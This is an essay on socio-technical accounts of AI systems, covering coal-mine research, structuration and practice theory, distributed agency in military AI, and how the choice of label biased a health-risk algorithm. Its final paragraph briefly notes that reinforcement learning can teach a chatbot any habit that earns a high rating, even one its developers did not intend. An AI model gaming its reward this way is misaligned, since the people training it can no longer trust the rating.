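# Socio-technical accounts of AI systems: how human choices shape technology across development, use and retirement

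## What is a socio-technical account of an AI system?

In a socio-technical account, what an AI system does depends on both its software and the people who commission, build, buy, use and retire it. The term "socio-technical" comes from research on British coal mining around 1950. Researchers have since applied it to factories, offices, hospitals and armed forces, and it now appears regularly in writing on AI governance.

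*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a training workbook that the Alan Turing Institute produced for British civil servants, describes an overcrowded hospital that uses a model to rank patients for emergency care. The model wrongly classes one patient as ineligible. If the hospital has automated the whole process, the patient gets no emergency care and nobody reviews the decision. If a nurse oversees the system, knows the patient's history and has the power to override the output, she can catch the mistake. The hospital could also have the nurse decide herself, using the model's output alongside other information, or require her to approve every preliminary result. The model is the same in all four cases, but the patient may fare very differently. The result also depends on the people who defined "ineligible" and chose which records the model would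 learn from, and on those who bought the tool and decided how many staff would have time to check it.

### The coal mines

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body with roots in psychiatry, was looking for ways to raise output in British industry without heavy capital spending. Coal was the country's chief source of power, and the government had just nationalised the mines. Eric Trist, a founding member of the Institute, recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity in the mines lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

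Before mechanisation, small groups of miners were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal and largely managed themselves. With mechanised longwall mining, miners took out an entire wall of coal in one operation instead of working scattered sections, as the National Coal Mining Museum explains in *From Picks to Shearers*. The cycle typically ran over three shifts. One shift cut under the coal, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and the third moved the conveyor and supports forward. Managers gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors, whose methods Trist describes as coercive. Trouble on one shift, which was common underground, could prevent the following shifts from doing their work.

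Trist's collaborator Ken Bamforth, a former miner, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men working a new seam, the Haighmoor, in a way that surprised both researchers. Better roof control had made shorter coal faces possible, and the miners, with their union's support, had proposed working in groups that swapped jobs and shifts and needed very little supervision. This restored part of the older way of working, but with more mechanisation. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high, while the rest of the pit still had its usual problems.

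*Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951), the field's founding article, dealt with the conventional longwall. According to Trist, the Coal Board's divisional managers objected to any mention of Haighmoor in it. They were tightening their control to speed up mechanisation and feared the change in power that self-governing groups would bring.

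The two men concluded from the mines that engineers and managers should design machinery and the organisation of work together. A better machine can still leave a mine performing poorly if introducing it breaks up the working relationships that production depends on. For Trist, economic performance and job satisfaction both depended on how well people and equipment fit together. Practitioners adopted the slogan "the joint optimization of the social and technical systems" (Mumford, 2006, *The story of socio-technical design*).

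Haighmoor on its own was weak evidence, because the geology and the length of the face had changed along with the organisation of work. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised extract from a 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, reports a much tighter comparison between two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and its own pay. On the other, 41 men shared all the tasks and a single payment, and rotated jobs and shifts by their own scheme.

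Miners were absent for 20.0% of possible shifts on the conventional face and 8.2% on the shared one. The conventional teams spent about a third of their time on work outside the production cycle, and most of that was extra work that one group had created for another. The cutters, for example, were paid by the yard and had little concern for how much they left the next shift to dig out. On the shared face, such work took up at most 0.5% of the time. Because the shared face had thicker coal and better haulage, the researchers compared each face's output with an estimate of its own potential instead of comparing raw tonnage. The conventional face reached 67% of its potential, before any adjustment for its haulage, and the shared face reached 95%.

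Two faces are a small sample. The men on the better one had also formed their own team and worked under a different pay scheme, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rotation from the effects of pay or a more motivated crew. But the machinery was nearly the same, and all of these are differences in the people and their working arrangements.

### Two simpler views

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Trist saw engineers act on this view. They designed whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require and assumed that better pay or friendlier management could later compensate workers for any harm. He called this the technological imperative, and thought Haighmoor had shown that it "could be disobeyed with positive economic as well as human results".

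The later history of the mines fits his view less well. Allsop and Wray argue in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that miners' groups kept their autonomy through changes in pay and several new technologies, but lost it when management imposed full automation with surveillance systems that made the whole labour process visible. Some technologies leave less room for autonomy than others. Mumford's example is the moving assembly line, where the belt sets the worker's pace all day, although Volvo and other Swedish manufacturers tried in the 1980s to replace the line with group work.

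The successful experiments rarely lasted, which a determinist could also cite as support. In the East Midlands coalfield, self-governing groups did consistently well until a new divisional chairman took over. Managers then judged the whole project by its cutting machine, preferred a rival machine, and ended the research. Within a year or two the conventional system was back. Managers and a union pay deal had ended group working, which the cutter had not ruled out. The episode seems to be evidence against both determinism and the idea that workers are free to choose how to organise their work.

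The neutral-tool view makes the opposite mistake. On this view, a technology does nothing until someone uses it, and its effects, good or bad, are due to the user. This is partly right, because the nurse in the triage example can change the outcome, but other people have already limited what her tool can do. Leslie and colleagues mention developers who leave indicators of deprivation out of a model for clinical diagnosis. Such a model may serve poorer patients badly even if the doctor is conscientious, and the doctor may have no way of noticing.

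Trist preferred to say that a society's material and symbolic cultures produce each other. This idea is suggestive but imprecise. The sociologist Anthony Giddens's theory of structuration, and Wanda Orlikowski's application of it to technology, gave a fuller account of how the two influence each other.

### Cause, composition and responsibility

Writers who call an AI system socio-technical may be making any of three claims, often without distinguishing them. The causal claim is that human choices affect what the system does. The constitutive claim is that people and rules are part of the system, just as the code is. The normative claim is that governance and responsibility must therefore cover those people and their choices.

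The Durham coal faces provide a test of the causal claim. A researcher can hold the machine roughly constant, vary the organisation around it and measure the difference, and the result could have contradicted the claim.

The constitutive claim is harder to test. In *Integrators at War*, a study of AI advice on whether a state should go to war, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) treat four elements as one system: the developers, the users, the machine, and the "integrators" who fit the machine into an existing organisation. In their view, this system starts to form when political and military leaders first discuss what problem they want to solve, long before any AI is ready for use. No measurement could settle whether those discussions are part of the system or only come before it. Where to draw the boundary is a choice, and the sensible test is whether it helps people see things they would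 otherwise miss. Müller and colleagues have a decent argument that their boundary does, because when something goes wrong, people tend to blame design faults or user error and overlook the integrators.

A boundary can also be too wide. An analyst who counts every voter and taxpayer as part of a government's AI system will have trouble saying what is outside it. Trist's colleague Fred Emery wanted to reserve the word "socio-technical" for organisations that depend directly on equipment and materials for their output. He excluded organisations that deal mainly with norms or their members' interests, even if they also use some technology.

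Leslie and colleagues argue that because human choices and values enter at every stage of a project, the people at each stage have a responsibility to anticipate how the system will affect others. Mitt Regan, a professor of jurisprudence at Georgetown, takes a similar step for weapons in *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), an essay for the Lieber Institute at West Point. He suggests spreading accountability over many people at many points instead of searching for one agent who bears all of it. Both positions may well be right, but neither follows solely from the claim that human choices shape a system. A firm that supplied timber props to a coal mine affected the mine's output but was hardly responsible for how managers divided the shifts. To get from influence to responsibility, one also needs premises about what a person could foresee, what they could control and what their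 role required of them.

Someone can also hold one of these claims without holding the others. A hospital regulator can require training for nurses who use a triage model (a normative position) without any opinion on whether nurses are components of it. An engineer can accept that purchasing decisions change how a model performs and still define the system as the software. Evidence from an accident, an experiment or a court case may therefore support one claim without affecting the other two.

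The normative part has also changed since the 1950s. Mumford describes a movement that wanted humane jobs and workplace democracy for the people who operated the machines. Writers on AI worry at least as much about people who are affected by a system but don't operate it, such as patients or civilians in a war. Mumford says the older programme declined in the 1980s and 1990s despite its good results, as firms turned to lean production, downsizing and cost cutting.

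### The lifecycle

Leslie and colleagues divide an AI project into twelve stages, grouped in three phases. The table lists one typical human decision for each stage, drawn from their descriptions.

| Phase | Stage | A typical human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Project planning | Is a model the right answer to this problem at all? |
| Design | Problem formulation | What should the model predict, and what measurable stand-in will do if the real target is hard to measure? |
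| Design | Data extraction or procurement | Should the team gather new data or obtain an existing dataset? |
| Design | Data analysis | Are the gaps and imbalances in the data serious enough to go back for more? |
| Development | Preprocessing and feature engineering | How should the team group people, for instance by ethnicity, and which facts should it leave out? |
| Development | Model selection and training | Which kind of algorithm suits the problem and the data? |
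| Development | Model testing and validation | Does the model do well enough on data it has not seen? |
| Development | Model reporting | What should the team record about the model's performance and how it was made? |
| Deployment | System implementation | Where does the model fit in the larger system around it? |
| Deployment | User training | What must users understand before they rely on an output? |
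| Deployment | Use and monitoring | Does the model still serve its purpose now that conditions have changed? |
| Deployment | Updating or deprovisioning | Should the team retrain the model or take it out of service? |

Leslie and colleagues say that the stages overlap, and they place problem formulation under design in one passage and under development in another. The stages also do not follow a strict order, because when a model loses accuracy in use, the team goes back to training or to the beginning.

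This scheme best fits an organisation that builds its own model. In it, "procurement" means acquiring data, and there is no separate stage for buying a finished system, which might be the hospital's most important decision in the triage example. Accounts of military AI fill some of the gaps. Regan's version starts with the decision whether to develop a technology for a given purpose and includes a review after deployment, whose lessons inform the next round of development. A December 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on military AI also lists sale and procurement. Together, these accounts give a lifecycle that runs from the decision to build through design, development, testing, procurement, deployment, use and review to retirement, although writers on military AI disagree about what "lifecycle" should cover.

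A human touchpoint is a point in the lifecycle where people make or check a decision that affects what the system does. The Lieber Institute essay notes that the United Kingdom has used the phrase in discussions of weapons, but it applies equally to a hospital. Every row of the table contains at least one touchpoint. Watching a screen without the authority to intervene or report would not count as one.

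Military interest in socio-technical ideas is fairly old. Trist saw the German Panzer divisions of the Second World War as a new socio-technical system, formidable because of how they linked men and machines. Walker, Stanton and colleagues argue in *A review of sociotechnical systems theory* that the classic theory has much to offer newer forms of command and control.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, but many use one close to this. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations to the people who formally make the decisions. In targeting, it might produce a list of people or buildings for an officer to accept or reject.

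The difference between the two lies partly in the arrangement around the software, as it did with the triage model. In principle, the same image-recognition program could feed a list to an officer or steer a missile directly. The word "formally" also matters in the definition of decision support. Regan reports the concern that people ordered to strike many targets quickly become less able to weigh other information and come to treat the machine's identification as sufficient grounds for an attack. The officer still decides, but someone else has set a pace that leaves little time to disagree.

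## How do structuration and practice theory explain the way people and technology shape each other?

Anthony Giddens developed structuration theory to explain how societies persist and change, but he did not explicitly address technology. Workplace researchers adopted the theory in the 1980s because it seemed to settle an old dispute among social scientists over whether structures such as laws and hierarchies determine what people do, or people create those structures through their own choices. Giddens argued that structures guide people's actions but exist only because those actions keep reproducing them.

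Language is a simple example. An English speaker has to follow a grammar she didn't invent if she wants people to understand her. The grammar limits how she can put things, but without it she couldn't say much at all. It exists only through the people who speak and write English, and every ordinary sentence helps keep it going. When enough speakers drop a rule, as most have dropped "whom" in conversation, the rule fades. Giddens called this two-way relationship the duality of structure.

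For Giddens, structures are the rules and resources that people draw on when they act. Orlikowski (1992), in *The Duality of Technology*, explained how this works in an organisation, where people share ways of interpreting events, have unequal power over one another and over things, and follow norms about proper conduct. A yearly staff appraisal involves all three. Manager and employee both know what "meets expectations" means, the manager controls the pay rise, and both would think it improper to skip the meeting. Holding it makes next year's meeting a little more certain. Giddens thought that people understand a great deal about such routines, though they can't always put it into words, and that even subordinates have some means of influencing their superiors. People can therefore change a routine, although they usually keep it going without meaning to.

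### Four influences

Orlikowski, an organisational researcher at MIT, thought that earlier studies of technology had each described only half of its relationship with people. Some measured technology's effects on organisations as though nobody had made it or could alter it. Others treated it as the product of choices, usually by managers and designers. She put Trist's socio-technical tradition in the second group, and thought it relied too heavily on good design and committed managers. Workplace politics, institutional habits and unintended consequences could undermine both, and she suggested that this might explain the tradition's mixed results. The fate of the self-governing groups in the East Midlands coalfield fits her criticism quite well.

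Her own thesis, the duality of technology, is that technology is a product of human action and also enables and limits that action. By "technology" she meant only hardware and software. Other researchers had included tasks and know-how in the term, and she objected that this prevented them from asking how people and machines affect each other. Her model has three elements: people, technology, and the institutional properties of an organisation, such as its hierarchy, culture and procedures. Four influences connect them.

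People produce technology. Designers build it, and users sustain it by maintaining, adapting and operating it. A machine that nobody uses, directly or indirectly, has no effect on anyone's work.

Technology also affects what people do. It makes certain tasks easier to do in one particular way, which discourages other ways of doing them. Orlikowski insisted that technology can't determine people's actions, since they can refuse to use it or use it differently, though their employer may punish them for it.

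Institutions influence how people design and use technology. One study she cites compared computer-controlled machine tools in the United States and Norway. Funding, labour relations and cultural traditions differed between the two countries, and their engineers designed very different machines.

People's use of technology then affects the institutions, usually by reinforcing them. An employee who works out the year's revenue on a spreadsheet reaffirms the accounting profession's rules, probably without thinking about it. Sometimes users change the arrangement instead. In one factory, engineers installed a manual workaround while they fixed the problems with a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on it, and when the grinder was fully working, they stopped the engineers from removing the workaround.

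How freely people can shape a technology at each of these points depends on its interpretive flexibility, the extent to which they can give it different meanings, designs and uses. Orlikowski borrowed the term from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. This flexibility varies with the technology's materials, the users' knowledge and motivation, and the power their organisation gives them. For example, an experienced programmer may find a tool flexible that a new recruit finds completely rigid.

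### Why technology looks fixed

Orlikowski argued that most people experience technology as a given, even though they keep remaking it, because design and use usually happen at different times and in different organisations. People at a software vendor know they could have built the product another way, but their customers see only the finished product. She thought researchers had made the same mistake as the customers, because those who studied design saw choices everywhere, while those who studied offices and factories saw a finished object with effects. She expected people to treat a technology less flexibly when its makers and users were further apart, and she expected that involving future users in design and trials would help.

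A water tunnel in Lancashire, an example she takes from Brian Wynne, shows the danger of this distance. Its designers in the 1970s expected industry and population to grow and assumed that the pumps would run continuously at full capacity. A decade later the region was in an economic slump and needed far less water, so the operators ran the pumps only occasionally and left the water standing for weeks. A large void formed in the tunnel and led to a methane explosion that killed a number of people. Safe operation had depended on an economic forecast, but the operators no longer knew this and the people who had made the forecast were long gone.

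### Software tools at a consulting firm

Orlikowski applied her model to a software consultancy that she calls Beta. In 1987 it earned $600 million in fees and had over 13,000 consultants in more than 50 countries. She spent eight months there, observed five projects for an average of four weeks each, and conducted 120 formal interviews of about an hour and a half. She chose projects that together covered every phase of building a software system.

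Beta's senior managers wanted to finish projects faster, with fewer consultants on each, and to rely less on what individual employees knew. They had a small group of technical specialists build "productivity tools", programs that automated parts of the consultants' work. The specialists based these on the firm's official method for developing systems. Consultants had often ignored this method in favour of their own judgement, but managers could now use the tools to enforce it.

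Consultants used to lay out each computer screen by hand, which was slow. With the tool, they entered the items a screen should contain and it arranged them. This saved a lot of time but limited them to layouts that matched the tool's templates. They could still design a screen by hand if a client disliked the result, but schedules were tight and bypassing the tools usually earned a reprimand. So they told clients that the tools could only work one way, and clients who knew little about computers believed them. Orlikowski concluded that the "technological imperative" at Beta was partly a story that employees told because of deadline pressure.

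On one project the consultants found the tools so restrictive that they secretly worked around them for about a month. Managers caught them and told them they weren't team players. But the consultants also persuaded their project managers that their complaint was valid, and technical specialists altered the tools. Such resistance mostly came from people with computer science degrees or experience from before the tools. Orlikowski expected it to become rarer, because the firm was training more and more recruits on the tools alone, who wouldn't know that the work could be done differently.

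The study is rich, but it illustrates the model more than it tests it. Consultants reproduced the firm's structure by complying and altered it by rebelling. The model allows for both, and it is hard to think of anything they could have done that would have contradicted it.

### One scanner in two hospitals

In 1986 the organisational researcher Stephen Barley published a study that came closer to testing how people and technology shape each other. As Orlikowski reports it, he followed two hospitals as they introduced similar CT scanners, which produce cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. In both, the scanner disrupted established roles and the ways staff dealt with one another, and the structure of the department changed, with decision-making becoming more decentralised. But the two departments responded to the scanner differently.

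This design has the same strength as the comparison of the Durham coal faces. The scanner's arrival set off changes in both departments, which suggests that it made a difference, but the departments did not end up alike, which suggests that it did not determine how people worked. Barley concluded that technologies influence organisations in orderly ways, but that the influence depends on each organisation's history. Because he studied only two hospitals, which no doubt differed in many ways, it is difficult to tell which parts of that history mattered.

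Barley treated the CT scanner as a trigger whose meaning varied from place to place while its physical form stayed the same. Orlikowski accepted this for CT scanners, which have fairly standard functions, but thought it described information technology poorly, because users can change what software does as well as what it means to them.

### Structures that exist only in use

In *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, Orlikowski (2000) rejected the claim, which she had made in 1992 and other researchers shared, that designers build social structures into a technology. People keep modifying technologies long after designers have finished with them, so an account that starts from a stable set of built-in structures will miss a good deal. She also admitted that the claim departed from Giddens, who had written that "structure only exists in and through the activities of human agents".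 A structure inside a machine would exist outside anyone's activity. This is the main objection a follower of Giddens could raise against her 1992 model.

In Orlikowski's revised theory, a piece of software has properties, such as menus and stored data, but these become rules and resources only when people regularly use them. Her example is the software that many Americans use for their tax returns. For most of the year it sits unopened and structures nothing. In the weeks before the April deadline, people use it intensively, and it guides what they enter and how they calculate. Some use it differently, for instance to print blank forms that they fill in by hand. Orlikowski called the pattern that people produce through repeated use a technology-in-practice. She compared it to the way people shop, an idea she took from the anthropologist Jean Lave. A supermarket is the same building for everyone,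 but a shopper may never go down half the aisles, so those aisles play no part in her shopping.

She supported this "practice lens" with studies of Notes, a program for sharing messages and databases that Lotus released in 1989. Its developers, at a small company called Iris, wanted it to help people collaborate, and they let every user build new applications with it. The table shows what she found at Iris, at a multinational consultancy she calls Alpha, and in the customer support department of a software company she calls Zeta. The last column gives her three kinds of enactment. In *inertia*, people use a technology so little that their work stays the same. In *application*, they use it to improve what they already do. In *change*, they use it to work in a substantially different way.

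| Users | Their setting | What they did with Notes | Kind of enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris developers | Start-up with little hierarchy | Collaborated on building Notes itself | Application |
| Alpha's technology staff | Cooperative, no hours to bill | Shared technical problems and solutions | Application |
| Most of the Alpha consultants studied | Competitive, hours billed to clients | Checked their email now and then | Inertia |
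| A smaller group of Alpha consultants | The same | Sent memos and files faster | Application |
| Zeta's support specialists at first | Cooperative, rewarded as a team | Logged customers' calls and searched for earlier solutions | Application |
| Zeta's support specialists later | The same | Offered colleagues help unasked and trained recruits on past cases | Change |

Alpha's chief information officer had bought thousands of copies so that consultants around the world could stop solving the same problems separately. Orlikowski shadowed half a dozen managers and partners shortly after their training and found that they used the program for an average of two minutes a day. Some doubted it would help with their work, and the training had done little to persuade them. Many couldn't bill the time to a client. Others were afraid to share what they knew, because Alpha promoted people for expertise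 their colleagues lacked and eventually pushed out those it didn't promote.

At Zeta, the 50 support specialists recorded every customer's problem and how they had solved it. Their database grew from about 4,000 entries in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later. By then, they reported that a search alone could resolve up to half of new cases. Managers had started to reward good records. Then the specialists began to browse one another's open cases and offer advice, whereas before Notes they had helped colleagues only when asked. Nobody had planned this change, but managers encouraged experiments and let it develop.

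The comparison is good evidence against the idea that software determines how people work, because the product was essentially the same throughout. It is weaker evidence for predicting how people will use another program. Orlikowski describes almost identical conditions for the two patterns of use at Zeta, including competent users, team incentives and an emphasis on learning, yet she classes one as application and the other as change. Alpha's consultants also worked under the same competitive rules as each other, but some ignored Notes while others put it to good use. Knowledge, interest and time clearly mattered, but three companies are too few to show how much. Orlikowski called her generalisations provisional and expected further research to add other kinds of enactment.

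### Does the artefact get too little weight?

Designers matter even if structures exist only in use. The political theorist Langdon Winner made the classic case for this in the 1980s, when he argued that a design can settle a political question in advance. His best-known example was a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which he said kept out buses and therefore the poorer New Yorkers who depended on them. Later writers have disputed the history, but the argument still holds, because a low bridge blocks tall buses whatever their drivers are used to doing.

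Orlikowski cites Winner and agrees that makers build their assumptions into things, but she argues that these assumptions structure people's actions only once people use the thing regularly. This seems right for software like Notes. Winner's low bridge is a harder case because it takes effect the first time a bus approaches and also affects people who never go near it.

Actor-network theory, an approach from the sociology of science, gives artefacts a larger role. Madeleine Akrich, one of its contributors, says designers imagine users with particular skills and motives and then "inscribe" this vision in the object. The theory also counts things as participants in an event. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, quotes a definition of its term "actant" as "whoever or whatever takes part in the process", which would include both a nurse and a triage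 model. On this view, the capacity to act belongs to the relations between them rather than to either alone.

Writers on sociomateriality similarly doubt that people and technologies in work and organisations exist as separate things that then interact. They treat both as products of the practices that connect them. Orlikowski herself moved towards this view later in the 2000s. Kuss and Meske (2025), in *From Entity to Relation*, recommend it for thinking about AI agency, but they concede that many researchers have avoided it because its ontology is difficult.

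Orlikowski's practice lens of 2000 already contains a reply to part of the objection. She wrote that the physical properties of a thing always limit its uses, some more than others. People can do more with a method written in words than with a program, and more with a program than with a hard-wired machine. Connections also matter, so someone with a computer at home has more freedom than an air traffic controller at a workstation, who depends on a large system that other people depend on too. Her theory therefore does take account of the artefact, whose influence varies from case to case. Her earlier reason for keeping people and machines separate is also a decent answer to sociomateriality. A researcher who merges the two from the start will have trouble saying how one affected the other.

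But this does not fully answer Winner. The practice lens is about users, and many people affected by a technology never use it. A patient whom the hospital's triage model wrongly rejects cannot work around it, and if the hospital has automated the process, neither can a nurse. A practice theorist could correctly reply that hospital managers keep the system running and could stop at any time. But their decision is remote from the individual patient, and they may never hear about the mistake. For people in the patient's position, what the designers built in probably matters much more than it did for the consultants at Alpha.

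### What kind of thing is AI?

These theories all need an artefact that researchers can identify, such as a scanner or a copy of Notes. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman doubts that "AI" names one. She calls it "a cover term for a range of technologies of data processing", a description that Bode and Huelss (2024) quote with approval in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*. In 2023 she warned that people on all sides of the debate about AI, including its critics, tend to assume that it is one settled thing. Bode and Huelss prefer to write "AI technologies", partly to stress that organisations adopt them in varied and contingent ways.

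A hospital's triage model and a chatbot differ in their data, their makers and what a user can change, so a claim about how much "AI" limits human choice is likely to be false of one of them. Barley could compare two hospitals because he knew that their scanners were similar, but two organisations that have both "adopted AI" may be using quite different systems.

### Agency spread over people and machines

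Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study AI in warfare and international relations, think that AI also creates a problem for structuration theory itself. They write that the theory assumes a logical and temporal separation between agency and structure, and they doubt that this separation still holds when software derives its own rules from data. This is a questionable reading of Giddens, who used the duality of structure to deny that the two are independent. Their worry makes more sense as a point about knowledge. Giddens assumed that people understand a good deal about the rules they follow, and the rebels at Beta could resist the tools because they knew how the tools had been built. Even an expert user may be unable to follow how a machine-learning system reached its output, and is then in a poor position to object.

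Their alternative is distributed agency, the idea that the capacity to affect an outcome is spread over people and machines acting together. It resembles the actor-network idea of the actant, but Bode and Huelss define agency more narrowly and don't think that machines replace human actors. Bode and Nadibaidze, in *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*, argue that any agency we attribute to AI comes from human work that has become invisible by the time someone uses the system. Programmers set the basic parameters, other workers label the training data, and many people supply that data, often without thinking of themselves as part of the project. Orlikowski described the same gap between makers and users in 1992, but AI involves many more people on the makers' side.

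An article on *the material agency of a large language model* (2025) describes a larger network, which includes technology companies and environmental agents alongside the human workers. This helps correct the impression that a chatbot produces its text alone. It also brings back the difficulty of deciding where a socio-technical system ends, because we learn little about any one participant when agency is spread over so many.

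Bode makes the idea of distributed agency more usable by treating it as a spectrum, from arrangements that leave more room for human judgement to those that leave more to the machine. A decision-support system can search far more data than any officer could read, but its output may lack the context needed to understand people's behaviour. The arrangement lies towards the human end if the officer has the time and knowledge to supply that context, and towards the machine end if he rarely questions the output. Bode thinks this view is more realistic than dividing tasks according to what humans and machines each do best, because handing a task to a machine changes the remaining work and can create new weaknesses.

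However, Bode uses "agency" in two senses. She defines human agency as a capacity to decide and act that involves reasons, but describes machine agency as the way a system processes data and produces outputs, which doesn't require the system to have reasons. The two ends of the spectrum therefore represent somewhat different things. An officer who does whatever the software recommends has lost influence over the result, but that doesn't necessarily mean the software has gained the ability to choose. Distributed agency describes well how people and machines jointly produce an outcome, but the question of who could have decided otherwise is still about the people.

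There is also little evidence so far on where real arrangements fall along the spectrum, and Bode's own placements are illustrative. The Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024), a Danish research project that she leads and that runs until July 2028, began from the premise that scholars in international relations had not yet captured distributed agency or its consequences for war. Scholars also disagree about how much difference AI will make. *Reassembling Agency* (2025), a study of AI in science that draws on actor-network theory, argues that AI continues long-standing patterns of scientific practice. It focuses on how scientists debate and arrange what to leave to people and what to machines. Bode and Nadibaidze, by contrast, think that working with AI may fundamentally change the quality of human agency in war. Both could be correct, since scientists usually have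 more time to check a result than soldiers do.

### Where people have most choice

These writers' theories imply different answers about how much choice people have at each stage of a system's life, though none of the writers ranks the stages this way.

| Theory | Where choice should be widest | What should narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski's 1992 model | During initial development, and later wherever users know enough to alter the technology | Distance between makers and users, and routine |
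| Barley's account of the scanners | When a machine arrives and staff work out new roles around it | The department's own history |
| Orlikowski's practice lens | In everyday use, at any time | Rigid hardware, tight connections to other systems, and habit |
| Winner's view of artefacts | Before and during design | Completion of the artefact |
| Actor-network theory and sociomateriality | At no particular stage, since it depends on the relations between people and things | Relations that leave few alternatives |
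| Distributed agency | Wherever people have the time and information to question an output | Speed, large volumes of data, and outputs that nobody can check |

These differences affect what an organisation should do when something goes wrong. Suppose the hospital's nurses approve nearly all of the triage model's rankings. Winner would have the hospital look at how the developers defined eligibility. Under the 1992 model, the hospital should find out whether any nurses took part in the design or the trials. Someone using the practice lens would go to the ward and ask what managers reward and how a typical shift runs. Bode would want to know whether a nurse has enough time and information to disagree.

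People using Notes and the scanners got different results from much the same machine, which is a reason to start by studying use on the ward. But in all those cases, the result depended on what someone did with the machine. Once the hospital automates the whole process, the main choice left during use is whether to keep the model running, and the people who designed, bought and set up the model make most of the decisions that affect the patient.

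## Which human choices shape an AI system before anyone uses it?

By the time a hospital buys a triage model, its developers have decided what it will predict, which data and labels will represent patients, what the training will reward, which of several good models to keep, and which tests it has to pass. In machine learning, developers usually supply examples and a goal instead of writing the rules that turn a patient's record into a score. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples and the goal. If the goal is slightly wrong, the model will be wrong in the same way, even if the training goes perfectly.

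### The question

Problem formulation means turning a vague aim into something that a particular dataset records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known study of how this can go wrong. It examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems and insurers used to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Becker's Hospital Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, named the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

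The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care. No database has a column for need, so the manufacturer had the algorithm predict how much each patient would cost. This choice was reasonable because sick people generally cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used algorithms.

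Researchers outside a company can rarely see how its algorithm works, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the prediction target and the patients' later health. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and asked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same outcomes. A score *R* is unbiased for an outcome *Y* if E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White], where E is the average.

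The answer depended on whether patients were compared by cost or by health. In the top 5% of scores, average annual costs were nearly equal, at $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

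To measure the disparity, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Nobody had built an algorithm that would select patients this way.

### Data and labels

A label is the answer that comes with each training example, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, in Leslie and colleagues' example. In the hospital algorithm, the label was cost. The algorithm was not given patients' race, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients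 differently. Because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, an accurate forecast of their costs understated their needs. Crime-prediction tools have a similar weakness because they are trained on recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look.

The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

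| What the model predicted | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The racial make-up of the group varied far more between models than their performance did. This is clearer evidence for the causal claim than the comparison of the two Durham coal faces, because the patients and the training method stayed the same.

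The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same sample, inputs and training process, but changed the predicted outcome from cost to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

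Doctors had a chance to correct the original error, because the hospital asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have produced 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors weren't entirely free, but a better result was clearly possible at this touchpoint.

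In 2019 the researchers still hoped that a future version would use the improved label, so the 84% describes a trial on existing data, not a change in anyone's care. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, put the study on its *PrivacyCon 2020 agenda*. In April 2021 the agency warned that selling or using racially biased algorithms is an unfair and deceptive practice under the law it enforces, as the privacy group EPIC (2021) reported.

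Since the Obermeyer study, researchers have looked for ways to catch bad labels earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared cost and health as labels using data on only 1,024 patients. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for bias.

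### What the training rewards

Chatbot developers usually add a stage called reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. Developers decide what the rating includes and how much each part counts. A model can therefore pick up any habit that earns a good rating, whether or not the developers intended it.

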